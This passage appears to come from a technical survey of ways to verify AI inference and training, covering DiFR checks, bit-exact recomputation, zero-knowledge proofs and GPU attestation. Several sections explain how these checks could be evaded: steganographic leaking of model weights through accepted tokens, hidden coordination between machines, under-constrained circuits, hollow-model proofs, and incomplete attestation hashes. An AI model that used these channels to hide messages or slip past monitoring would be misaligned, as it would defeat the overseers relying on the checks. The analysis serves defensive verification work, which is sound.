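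*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model whose training relied on answers generated by untrusted computers. Validators used TOPLOC to check the computations, up to 100 times faster than the computers had generated the answers. Contributors received rewards for valid batches and penalties for invalid ones. They couldn't predict which batches the validators would check, so they had a reason to be honest in all of them.

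TOPLOC can show that a model processed a text, but not that the model generated it. If a provider generates the answer with a cheaper model and then runs the large model over the finished text, the large model's activations are genuine and the provider passes the check. Processing the finished text costs much less than generating it with the large model, so the provider could still save money.

Karvonen and colleagues address this with Token-DiFR, which checks the choice of tokens. The verifier uses the provider's seed to recompute the total for every token and gives the provider's token a score:

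gap = (highest total) − (total of the provider's token)

In the earlier example, the gap is 0 if the provider reported "London" and 5.3 − 5.1 = 0.2 if it reported "Paris". The verifier caps very large gaps to limit the effect of outliers, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares the result with the average from runs it knows to be honest. The provider has to share its seed and sampling method but doesn't store any extra data about each token.

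More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs, and over 95% often still matched when the provider had made a minor change to the setup. Most tokens therefore don't help distinguish the two cases, so the verifier needs a few hundred or thousand of them. When the weights had been cut to 4 bits, 300 tokens separated honest from dishonest batches almost perfectly, scoring above 0.999 out of 1 on a measure that considers only detection thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches. Providers can also save memory more subtly by storing the KV cache, the model's working memory of the conversation, in 8 bits. Detecting this typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

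The check's sensitivity depends on how many kinds of honest setup the verifier allows. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, Karvonen and colleagues could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 when both sides used the same hardware and software, but not when they pooled runs from different GPUs. One common software package, run honestly, differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit cache did. They left it out of the honest pool for the main results because including it would have meant tolerating the cache change too. A verifier would also have to decide whether to allow such a package, and a prover would have an interest in arguing for the wider tolerance.

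Activation-DiFR, a second method from the same paper, gathers evidence from every token. The provider multiplies the activations by a random matrix that both sides know, which compresses thousands of numbers into a few while roughly preserving distances. Two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights. To detect the 8-bit cache in a Llama model on matching hardware, Activation-DiFR needs 0.31 bytes per token and TOPLOC needs 0.63. With the Qwen model on an A100 and the verifier on an H200, Activation-DiFR needs 7.25 bytes and TOPLOC needs 32. Like TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR can't show which model generated the text, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend adding Token-DiFR where the stakes are high.

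All these methods require the verifier to have the model's weights. Customers can use these methods to check providers of open models, and a company can use them to check its own servers, but a customer of a closed model can't use them without help. Even with an open model, a customer who doesn't know the sampling seed can only test at temperature zero, and a dishonest provider might serve the full model only for those requests.

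### Reproducing every bit

The other way is to remove the discrepancies. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of them are predictable, and that a verifier who knows the right details can reproduce a computation down to the last bit. The prover would have to record:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the format it used
- how it divided the model among chips
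- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at each forward pass

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one integer per pass. If the server mixes reading prompts and writing answers in one pass, the prover also has to record each request's length and status. With these details fixed, repeated runs on unmodified software gave identical results, as did runs on different GPUs of the same type. Results also matched between an H100 and an H200, which share arithmetic circuits, but differed between an A100 and an H100.

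A verifier without the right chip can emulate it in software. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces how an Nvidia GPU rounds each result, including its approximations of functions such as exponentials. For one of the two main kinds of block in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the program matched four GPU types bit for bit: the A100, L40, L40S and H100. For attention, the other and more complex kind, it matched all 71 million intermediate values in a test with 4,000 tokens. It also matched a complete forward pass of the model on the A100.

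The method fails when parallel parts of a chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. The results of these "atomic" additions are unpredictable, but Cankaya found them only in certain routines for models with integer weights, including the tested version of Kimi-K2-Thinking. The program also failed to match one layer on the H100 for a 100-token text, where Nvidia's library had switched to a proprietary routine. The program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include most frontier models. Several such models did give identical results when run repeatedly on real GPUs, so the obstacle is probably the work of extending the program. Training is harder to check because its backward pass, which calculates gradients, uses atomic additions more often.

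Imitating a GPU is slow, but checking only a random sample keeps the work manageable. If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 sequences has a 96% chance of catching at least one. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and sequences of average length, Cankaya estimates that the raw arithmetic would take about three server processors a day. The most demanding case, with longer texts and ten times as many samples, would take 275 processors a day. Imitating the order in which the GPU adds numbers multiplies both figures by at least ten, so a realistic range is about 30 to several thousand processors.

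Exact checking also catches changes that a tolerant check misses. When Cankaya ran a model on an A100 and repeated the run on an H100, changing the quantization format caused more than 20 times as much deviation as changing the chip, but changing the batch size caused no more than changing the chip. A prover could therefore add undeclared requests to a batch without failing a tolerant check on other hardware. An exact check can expose the wrong batch size, but not always, because batch size no longer affected the results when the model was reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. The content of the other requests in the batch never affected the results, so a prover could report the right number of requests and still lie about their content.

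### What deterministic software costs

A prover can avoid recording batch sizes by using software that always adds numbers in the same order, however many requests it is handling. Thinking Machines Lab tested such software on a server producing 1,000 answers from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. According to its post, the server took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds with an improved version. The improved version therefore took 62% longer than the standard software, though people who discuss AI verification sometimes put the lab's slowdown at about 5%. The loss of about 20% that Cankaya cites is the post's figure for matrix multiplication alone. The deterministic software also produced 1,000 identical answers about Feynman.

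Later software is faster. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a 34% overhead for SGLang, an open-source program for running models. According to Cankaya, the Chinese developer DeepSeek describes the overhead of its V4 models' deterministic routines as minimal, and as negligible for the part that makes decoding independent of batch size. DeepSeek is describing its own software in general terms, so this can't settle whether 5% is realistic. Large-scale use is clearly possible, though, since Cursor's *Mixture of Kittens* describes a fully deterministic routine that the company uses to train its coding model on tens of thousands of GPUs.

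*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* points out that results from these routines can still change with the number of GPUs that share each calculation. Removing the effect of batch size also has a drawback, because the verifier can then no longer tell from the output whether the prover misreported the batch size. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require the prover to use software whose results depend on whatever the verifier wants to check.

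### Tolerance as a hidden channel

If a check accepts more than one token at some position in an answer, the prover can use its choice of token to hide a message in ordinary-looking output, which is called steganography. Choosing between two acceptable tokens sends one bit, and choosing among A acceptable tokens sends log₂ A bits. The capacity of the whole answer is the sum over all its positions.

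*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) estimates how much this matters for the theft of model weights. In its scenario, an intruder controls a company's inference server and hides the weights in answers to an accomplice's prompts. The company logs each prompt, answer and seed, and a separate server checks a random sample using Token-DiFR. To go unnoticed, the intruder can use only tokens that the check would accept.

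In experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, about 2% of positions had more than one plausible token when the seed was fixed. If each of those positions allowed two tokens, an intruder could hide at most about 0.02 bits per token in an answer, or 20 bits in 1,000 tokens. A free choice from a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens carries 17 bits. Rinberg and colleagues prove a bound of this kind, but it requires that the intruder's accomplice doesn't know the seed and that the intruder has little time to search for suitable answers. The intruder might also find prompts that produce more positions with several plausible tokens than usual.

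Rinberg and colleagues' main experimental result is a looser bound, which holds even if the accomplice knows the seed. It counts all the information that the accepted tokens could encode, whether or not anyone knows a way to use it. Token-DiFR alone was unreliable because about 0.1% of honest tokens from the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model looked as suspicious as possible. They therefore added a second test, based on a token's rank in the model's scores before any randomness. A suspicious token among the top eight can carry at most 3 bits, so the company can treat it less severely than one from far down the list.

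For the Qwen model, the combined test limited the information that could be hidden in the outputs to less than 0.5% of what would be possible without it. (Rinberg and colleagues give the false-alarm rate as 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in their list of contributions.) If a server sends out enough text to leak a one-terabyte model in a day without the test, the theft would take more than 200 days with it. By then the company may have found the intruder, or the model may be out of date. But an intruder could still leak up to 5 GB a day, which is enough to steal something smaller, such as the code for a new training method.

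Exact recomputation would close this channel in the answers that the verifier checks. It leaves only one acceptable token at each position, so each token can carry log₂ 1 = 0 bits of hidden data. But the seed must be fixed before the prover sees the answer, or the prover could send a message through its choice of seed. Answers the verifier doesn't check can still carry hidden data, so a prover willing to take a small risk of being caught could send a little.

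The bound is relevant to more than theft, because a prover could also use hidden messages to coordinate undeclared work between machines whose traffic a verifier is watching. Rinberg and colleagues assume a tamper-evident log, an honest verification server, a secret method of choosing samples, and no way for data to leave except in the answers. A company defending itself against an intruder can try to meet these conditions, but several become difficult to meet when the company itself is the suspect. The verifier then needs its own evidence that the log is complete, such as a record from network taps, which one pilot project has combined with DiFR.

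### Who must trust the recomputation server

A company guarding against theft can also run the recomputation server itself. When the prover and verifier are rivals, ownership of that server is a problem. If the verifier supplies the hardware, it can be confident that the recomputation happened, and it can read the code and check the weights against a list of approved models. But the server then holds the prover's weights, software and users' prompts, and the prover has to worry that hidden components will leak them.

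Physical isolation and a very slow outgoing connection would help protect the weights. At 1,000 bits per second, copying a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take about 250 years. The slow connection would hardly protect smaller secrets, such as algorithms. A 10 KB description of a new training method would take 80 seconds to send, and a private conversation could take even less time.

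If only the prover trusts the server, these secrets stay safe, but the verifier learns much less. The verifier can compare hashes of the server's inputs and outputs with the earlier commitments, and limit how much data goes in and how long the machine runs. It can't read the code or recognise the weights, so it can't tell whether the program that reproduced an output was an approved model answering a question or one step of a training run. One response is to limit the data and computing power behind each output to less than useful training would need. The verifier must also know what was in the server's memory beforehand, because a machine that has already stored the right outputs can return them without computing anything.

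The trusted cluster in Shavit's scheme would avoid this dilemma, but both sides would have to trust it. Jin and colleagues used a trusted execution environment, which requires trusting the chip's manufacturer instead. Cankaya's program may make a shared server easier to build, since it runs on ordinary processors and the two sides could choose a type they both know how to inspect. They would still need to agree on who assembles and guards the server, and on what leaves the room when an inspection ends.

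## Zero-knowledge proofs of training and inference

With recomputation, the two sides must agree on who owns the server that holds the model. A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for a shared server. The prover runs the job on its own machines, so the weights stay there, and produces a proof that the verifier checks on its own computer. The proof is a file of a few hundred kilobytes to tens of megabytes. The drawback is that producing it takes far more computing power than the job itself.

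### What a proof guarantees

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s. Each proof concerns a precise statement, such as "there are weights that match this commitment and with which this network turns this prompt into this answer". The prover knows the weights and the verifier doesn't. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, list the properties that a proof about a language model should have:

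- Completeness: if the statement is true and the prover follows the rules, the verifier accepts the proof.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, even a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting the verifier to accept.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns that the statement is true and nothing else about the hidden data.
- Succinctness: the size of the proof and the time to check it grow more slowly than the computation.

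Soundness is probabilistic and assumes that the prover cannot break the underlying cryptography. Liang and colleagues estimate that their protocol has about 127 bits of security, which means a cheating prover would need roughly 2^127 attempts to get a false proof accepted.

A zero-knowledge proof hides only information left out of the statement being proved. In most systems for language models, that statement specifies the architecture, including the number and width of the layers, which many companies also keep secret.

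In the simplest proofs, the verifier sends random questions and the prover answers them. To produce a file that anyone can check later, the prover instead derives each question from a hash of everything it has written so far. It can't choose convenient questions, because changing an earlier answer changes all the later questions.

### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

Proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a large prime p, which wrap around at p as hours do on a clock, so fractions must first become whole numbers. Multiplying by 1,000, for example, turns 0.125 into 125. Each step of the computation becomes an equation, called a constraint. A network with one weight w that turns an input of 3 into an output of 6 gives the constraint w × 3 − 6 = 0. Together, the constraints form a circuit, and a large model's circuit links billions of hidden weights and intermediate values.

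Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of matrix products. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a product with much less work than computing it. Suppose the prover claims that AB = C, where

- A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4)
- B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8)
- C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50)

The verifier picks a random vector r, say (1, 2), and compares A(Br) with Cr. Br is (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23), so A(Br) is (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143). Cr is (19 + 44, 43 + 100), which is also (63, 143). If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, Cr would have been (63, 145), and the check would have failed.

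The verifier must choose r after the prover has fixed C. A prover who knew r was (1, 2) could change the second row of C to (45, 49), and the two errors would cancel. If the verifier draws the entries of r from all p possible values, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/p, or about one in two billion for a 31-bit prime. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in the usual way takes 69 billion multiplications, while this check takes 50 million.

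Freivalds' check requires the verifier to have all three matrices, and one of them usually holds the secret weights. The sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in the early 1990s, avoids this requirement. It reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about a single value of a polynomial.

The top-left entry of C is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The polynomial a(x) = 1 + x represents the row (1, 2), since it equals 1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1. Likewise, b(x) = 5 + 2x represents the column (5, 7). Their product is g(x) = 5 + 7x + 2x², so the claim becomes g(0) + g(1) = 19. The prover sends g, and the verifier confirms that 5 + 14 = 19. The verifier then picks a random x, say 10, and checks that g(10) = a(10) × b(10). Both sides equal 275.

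A prover who claimed the sum was 20 would have to send a different polynomial, such as 5 + 8x + 2x². At x = 10 this gives 285, and the verifier rejects the claim. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so a false claim survives the round with probability at most 2/p.

Longer sums use polynomials with more variables. A row of 16,384 (2^14) numbers needs 14 variables, so the protocol takes 14 rounds. Each round sets one variable to a random value and halves the number of terms. The verifier can also check the whole product C with one sumcheck by taking a random combination of its entries.

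At the end, the verifier needs a(10) and b(10) but must not see the row or the column. The prover therefore uses a polynomial commitment, which fixes the hidden numbers in advance and later lets the prover reveal the polynomial's value at one point, with evidence that the value is correct. The prover also masks the numbers it sends so that they reveal nothing about the weights. The verifier works backwards through the network. Each sumcheck turns a claim about a layer's output into claims about its weights and its input, which is the previous layer's output.

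### Why exponentials and rounding cost more

Other parts of a network don't reduce to additions and multiplications. ReLU, a common function, replaces negative numbers with zero, but numbers modulo p have no sign, since −1 and p − 1 are the same number. Softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, uses exponentials and division. Provers usually handle such functions with lookup tables. The prover and verifier both know a table of every possible input and its output, and the prover shows that each of its hidden input-output pairs is in the table.

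A lookup table for 16-bit inputs has 65,536 rows, and one for 32-bit inputs would have more than four billion. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a method that keeps the tables small by splitting inputs into pieces of 5 to 12 bits. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) splits the inputs to softmax, which works because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. Since e^−(256a + b) = e^−256a × e^−b, two tables of 256 rows can replace one of 65,536.

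These functions still take up most of the proving time. In benchmarks by Liang and colleagues on models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, softmax accounted for 56–64% of it. Multiplying by the weights took only 4 to 6 of the 41 to 59 seconds.

Floating-point arithmetic adds to the difficulty because it rounds after almost every addition, and each rounding is another non-linear step. Rounding also breaks Freivalds' check. Computing A(Br) and Cr involves adding numbers in different orders, so the results can differ even if C is exactly what the GPU produced. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) estimates that checking one multiplication and addition, including rounding, takes about 90 constraints. One matrix product in the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 would need about 5 × 10^13 constraints, which would take more than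 a year and a half to prove at the paper's assumed speed of a million constraints a second on one GPU.

Most systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers before generating a proof. This does little damage. Sun and colleagues found that the perplexity of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, which is lower when the model predicts text better, rose only from 6.520 to 6.528. But the proof then describes the converted model. If a company serves the original, the two models will sometimes produce different tokens, and the verifier again has to allow a tolerance in which the prover can hide messages. A company can avoid this problem if it is willing to serve the converted model.

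### Measured costs

Before zkLLM (Sun et al.), the largest language model with a working proof system was GPT-2, which has at most 1.5 billion parameters. zkLLM proved a forward pass of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds. The prover first has to commit to the weights, which took another 986 seconds but is necessary only once per model.

Proofs of training are much less advanced than proofs of inference. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) presented a system called Kaizen in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. Kaizen proves each step of training, and each proof also confirms that the previous one was valid. The latest proof therefore covers the whole run so far, and it stays the same size as the run gets longer. For an image classifier with 10 million parameters, trained on 16 images at a time, each step took 22 minutes to prove.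 At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take more than four years.

| System | What it proved | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | One pass of a 13-billion-parameter language model over 2,048 tokens | 803 s | 188 kB | 3.95 s |
| Kaizen (2024) | One training step of a 10-million-parameter image classifier | 22 min | 1.36 MB | 0.10 s |
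| zkLLMPoT (2026) | The loss of a 1.1-billion-parameter language model on 512 tokens | 53 s | 17.3 MiB | 0.42 s |

The zkLLMPoT row sums separate benchmarks on synthetic numbers, so it is a weaker result than a complete proof of the same size.

Inference proofs have become much faster since 2024. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) proved a GPT-2 inference in under 25 seconds. According to a researcher's note, *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the proving time per token for GPT-2 fell from 3,600 seconds to 1.5 seconds in three years. *Sable* (November 2026) reports 23 to 24 milliseconds per token on one GPU. Its proof covering about 4,000 tokens took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents at a public rental price, and one covering about 16,000 tokens cost 28 cents.

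*Sable*'s proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as the inference they covered. In the 4,000-token test, all but 16 of the tokens belonged to the prompt. A commercial server also handles many users at once and spends less time on each, so the ratio would probably be higher there. The measured ratio is still far below the thousandfold or millionfold overheads that people often quote for zero-knowledge proofs of inference.

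Companies have begun to sell such proofs. The start-up Attestable launched in August 2026 with $20 million in seed funding, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. The first version of its product is limited to 16,000 tokens and uses integers for matrix multiplication.

Most progress on proofs of training has come from proving less of the training. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves steps of fine-tuning in which only a small set of added weights changes. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, proving a step takes about 250 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) avoids proving every step. In Liang and colleagues' method, which proves none of the training, the trainer commits to a finished checkpoint, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the trainer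 proves how well the checkpoint predicts them. The work this takes doesn't depend on the length of the training run. The proof can support a claim about a model's abilities, but it doesn't show how much compute the run used or what data went into it, so a regulator with a compute threshold would still have to trust the developer's report of compute use.

### A blueprint for frontier pre-training

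In 2025, Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a blueprint to show that the overhead could be a few percent. They reach this figure by proving only a random sample of the training, chosen after the trainer has committed to all of it.

Before the run, the trainer publishes a hash of the training data, the starting weights and a private specification of everything that happens in a training step. During the run, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. Network taps separately hash the data passing between servers, because a trainer that made all the records itself could invent a consistent history of a run that never happened. Each new hash includes the previous one, and the auditor signs the last one. The auditor waits until after signing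 to reveal a random seed, which it committed to before the run and which determines what the trainer must prove.

For each selected step, the trainer loads the saved weights and reruns the step on its own GPUs. It feeds the results into the proof as untrusted hints. The proof then shows that the hints match the hashes from the original run and that a random sample of them is correct. Each entry in a matrix product depends on only one row and one column, so the proof can recompute a sampled entry exactly as the GPU did, with the same rounding, without recomputing the others.

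The blueprint samples 4,605 entries from each matrix product it checks. If 1% of the entries are false, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that sampling reduces the work of proving a step by a factor of around 100,000. Proving a full step of Llama 3.1 would still take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. The proof would be about 200 kB.

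A mixed programme of proofs for a 100,000-step training run costing $100 million is estimated to cost $326,000, or 0.33% of the training budget. It consists of 10,000 proofs of single operations, 500 of half a layer's work, 100 of chains of six layers and ten of full steps.

That price is too low for the level of security in the formal analysis, which assumes the auditor samples 1,000 steps. If 1% of all steps are false, a sample of that size has only a 0.004% chance of missing them all. But 1,000 full-step proofs would cost about $14 million, or 14% of the budget. Ten full-step proofs would have less than a 10% chance of including a false step. The 10,000 cheaper proofs improve the odds, but each examines only one operation.

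A single false step would probably go undetected either way. Sampling 1,000 of 100,000 steps gives a 1% chance of picking it, and one step is enough to replace the declared model's weights with those of a model trained elsewhere.

Claims about the amount of compute are easier to check. If the trainer uses a wider model than it declared, the hashes of the weights have the wrong structure. Extra steps appear as extra exchanges in the network taps' records. If the trainer uses twice as much data as it declared, half of the steps contain data that it never committed to, and seven random checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one of these steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such an audit, which covers only the declared run, costs $15,000 to $25,000.

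### What the blueprint has yet to demonstrate

The projected overhead is 2–10% of the training cost, and most of it comes from making the training repeatable. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured this part on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with eight H100s. Training took 1.6% longer with texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% longer with texts of 8,192. Hashing with their test software added another 1.6–3.3%. The projection depends on better software cutting the hashing overhead to 0.5–1.5%. With the measured hashing overhead instead, the upper end would be 11.5%.

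Those tests left out tensor parallelism, in which several GPUs share each matrix product. The best repeatable setting the researchers found reduced communication speed between GPUs by 64%. They propose writing custom software to avoid this slowdown.

The proving times are estimates too. They assume 90 constraints per multiplication, though the number could be anywhere from 50 to 150, and a speed of a million constraints a second. Nobody has yet proved backpropagation, the part of a training step that calculates the gradients, for a complete language model in floating-point arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the highest-risk item in their plan and say that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol. They plan to demonstrate it first on a model with a million parameters, about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B.

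This is one of thirteen open problems that they list:

| Area | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Proofs | A shortcut for checking floating-point matrix products; fewer constraints per multiplication; a proof of backpropagation |
| Repeatable training | Attention software with less than 5% overhead; precise descriptions of how each type of chip rounds |
| Hardware | An open-design network tap for links of 400 gigabits a second; a reliable way to match network traffic to the model's numbers; a witness for traffic inside a server; telling hardware faults from cheating |
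| Wider use | Mixture-of-experts models; reinforcement learning; training across several sites |
| Software | Automatic conversion of ordinary training code into the private specification |

Hardware faults would complicate verification even when the trainer is honest. GPUs produce wrong results without warning perhaps once in 10,000 to 100,000 hours of use. At that rate, a run of ten million GPU-hours would contain 100 to 1,000 such errors. The verifier would have to tolerate them without letting a cheating prover pass off deliberate changes as hardware faults.

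Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, around mid-2029. They expect new chips designed for verification to take six to ten years. Their schedule requires progress on several of these problems at once, and it covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Most frontier models use a mixture-of-experts design and also go through long reinforcement learning. The blueprint makes a good case that proofs need not take hundreds of thousands of times as much compute as training, but its estimate of a few percent overhead is much less certain.

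### Proving one token in a billion

Sampling can make inference proofs practical even when each proof takes a lot of compute. Suppose that proving a token takes a million times as much compute as generating it, and that a data centre reserves 0.1% of its compute for proofs. It can then prove 0.001 / 1,000,000 of its tokens, or one in a billion. The prover first commits to all its inputs and outputs, and the verifier then picks which tokens must be proved.

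A prover that falsifies a billion tokens has a 37% chance of escaping detection, and one that falsifies 4.6 billion has a 1% chance. At 17 bits per token, a billion false tokens could carry about two gigabytes of hidden data. That is a lot for a secret algorithm but very little for a frontier training run, whose chips exchange far more at every step.

The calculation leaves out the context. A proof that starts from the text must also cover every token before the new one. With an average context of 10,000 tokens, the overhead rises from a million to ten billion, and the data centre could prove only one token in ten trillion.

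A server generates each token using the keys and values it stored for earlier tokens in the KV cache, instead of recomputing the whole context, and a proof can use them too. The prover can commit to the keys and values by hashing them as it produces them. A proof of one token then starts from the committed keys and values and covers only the computation of that token and its own keys and values. The verifier may request a proof for any earlier token, so the prover risks getting caught if it falsifies that token's cache entries.

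This restores the rate of one in a billion, but each false token can now carry more hidden data, because the prover can use the new keys and values as well as the token. The keys and values take up roughly 30 kB per token in a large model, so a billion false tokens could carry around 30 terabytes, about 15,000 times the earlier figure. That is enough for 30 copies of a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. Machines training together over this channel could exchange about 30 full updates of such a model, or a few thousand if they compressed each update a hundredfold. This limit would severely slow hidden training, but it would not stop the theft of the weights.

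Reducing the proof overhead would help the verifier more than any change to the sampling. At *Sable*'s overhead of about 50 times the original computation, the same 0.1% of compute would cover one sequence in 50,000. If the prover falsified 50,000 sequences of 4,096 tokens, they could carry at most 0.4 gigabytes of data. These proofs cover the whole context, so there are no separate keys and values to falsify. The main uncertainty is whether the overhead stays near 50 for frontier models on busy servers.

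### Circuits with missing constraints

All these probabilities assume that the circuit describes the computation correctly. If the programmer leaves out a constraint, the circuit is under-constrained, and the proof system will accept some false statements.

Neural networks that use whole-number arithmetic often have to divide a result by a fixed scale and drop the remainder. To show that 57 divided by 10 gives 5, the prover supplies the quotient 5 and the remainder 7, and the circuit checks that 10 × 5 + 7 = 57. The circuit must also check that the remainder is between 0 and 9. Otherwise, a quotient of 3 and a remainder of 27 would also pass.

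A missing constraint is hard to notice because proofs of true statements still verify. Testers have to look for false statements that the circuit accepts. In 2024, Stefanos Chaliasos and colleagues reviewed 141 vulnerabilities in real proof systems and found that missing constraints were by far the most common flaw in the circuits.

Sampling leaves a cheat with some risk of being caught, but a missing constraint in a circuit can remove that risk entirely. A state that found such a flaw would have a strong reason to keep it secret. The blueprint's circuits are especially prone to this flaw because they must reproduce the rounding of each type of GPU, which chip makers don't fully document. The program that checks the training would be public, so both sides could at least examine it before relying on it.

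### Valid proofs of less work

A valid proof shows only that the equations hold. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes how a provider could exploit this when the architecture is public and the weights are secret. The provider commits to weights for a large model in which some layers pass their input on unchanged, or in which only a small part of each layer affects the output. It can then use a much smaller model to compute exactly the answers that the large model would have given, so the proofs are valid.

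Gong and colleagues are mainly concerned with customers who pay for a large model and get a small one. The same attack could mislead a verifier who adds up declared jobs to account for a data centre's chips. If a declared model needs only a tenth of the work that its size suggests, up to 90% of the chip time attributed to it could be used for something else. The attack doesn't work if the verifier can tie the commitment to a known set of weights, which is possible for open models but much harder for secret ones.

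A proof also cannot show that no other computation took place. The prover can generate it days after the job, on a different machine, and its contents do not depend on what the other chips were doing. The blueprint relies on network taps to connect the proofs to a particular cluster.

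## Attestation and confidential computing on AI chips

An attestation is a short statement, signed by the chip, about its identity and the software it is running. Signing it takes almost no computing power, whereas a zero-knowledge proof takes far more than the job it covers. But the verifier of an attestation must trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the signing key. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have been able to produce attestations since the H100, as part of a feature called confidential computing.

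Confidential computing relies on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor. It appeals to cloud customers because a server's operator can normally read everything in its memory. AFTUNE uses trusted execution environments to re-run blocks of a fine-tuning job.

### From a fused key to a signed report

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organisation.

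Nvidia explains its attestation process only in outline. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it for the H100 from patents, open-source drivers and messages they intercepted between the software and the chip. With the server's main processor included, it works roughly like this:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret identity key into the chip. Every chip has a different key, which only a security processor inside the chip can read. Nvidia signs a certificate for the matching public key.
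2. When the GPU starts, it first runs code that nobody can change. It then loads its firmware in stages and checks Nvidia's signature on each stage.
3. The GPU hashes the firmware, which engineers call measuring it, and combines the result with its fused secret to derive a second key pair, the attestation key. The identity key signs a certificate for this new key.
4. The server's main processor, made by Intel or AMD, starts a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is software that behaves like a separate computer. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and records a hash of the software it starts with.
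5. Software in the virtual machine follows the GPU's certificates back to Nvidia's root certificate, which vouches for all the others. It uses its own copy of the root, in case someone has tampered with the driver that supplies the rest. It also asks an Nvidia service whether any certificate is no longer valid.
6. The GPU signs a report with its attestation key. The report contains 64 measurements of firmware and settings, along with version numbers. The software compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes for those versions.
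7. The main processor signs its own report about the virtual machine. A remote verifier checks this report together with the GPU's. The verifier also supplies a fresh random number for the report to include, so that nobody can reuse an old one.

The virtual machine and the GPU then encrypt the data that passes between them. The GPU also blocks the rest of the server from reading its protected memory.

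### What the report proves

If all the checks succeed and the keys are still secret, the verifier knows that a genuine Nvidia chip with approved firmware is in protected mode, and that a virtual machine started with particular software. The GPU's measurements do not cover the AI model. To support a claim about the model, the software in the virtual machine must hash the weights and add the hash to the data that the main processor signs. The verifier must also read this software's source code and confirm that building it produces a program with the reported hash.

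The hash may leave out something important, which Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail. If a setting that turns off a safety filter is stored outside the hashed files, the attestation report looks the same whether the filter is on or off. The security firm Trail of Bits found that incomplete measurement was a major source of vulnerabilities in WhatsApp's design for private AI. A hash taken at startup also can't reveal changes an attacker makes after breaking into the running virtual machine.

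The verifier has to trust Nvidia, as well as Intel or AMD, to protect their signing keys, publish accurate reference values and write sound firmware. Anyone who could use a vendor's keys to certify a chip that doesn't exist could sign reports about computations that never happened.

Outsiders can inspect only part of the design. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 encrypts the contents of commands to its control processor but leaves most of the accompanying bookkeeping data readable, so the server's owner could learn which operations were running and might be able to reorder or drop some of them. They could not assess the data path used by CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs, because Nvidia keeps much of that software closed. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

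### Overheads on one GPU and on several

Two papers from 2026 measure how much confidential computing slows Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100's. Both come from companies with a commercial interest in the technology, but both include unflattering results. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that a B300 in protected mode multiplied large matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed. The slowdown comes from moving data between the main processor and the GPU, and between GPUs.

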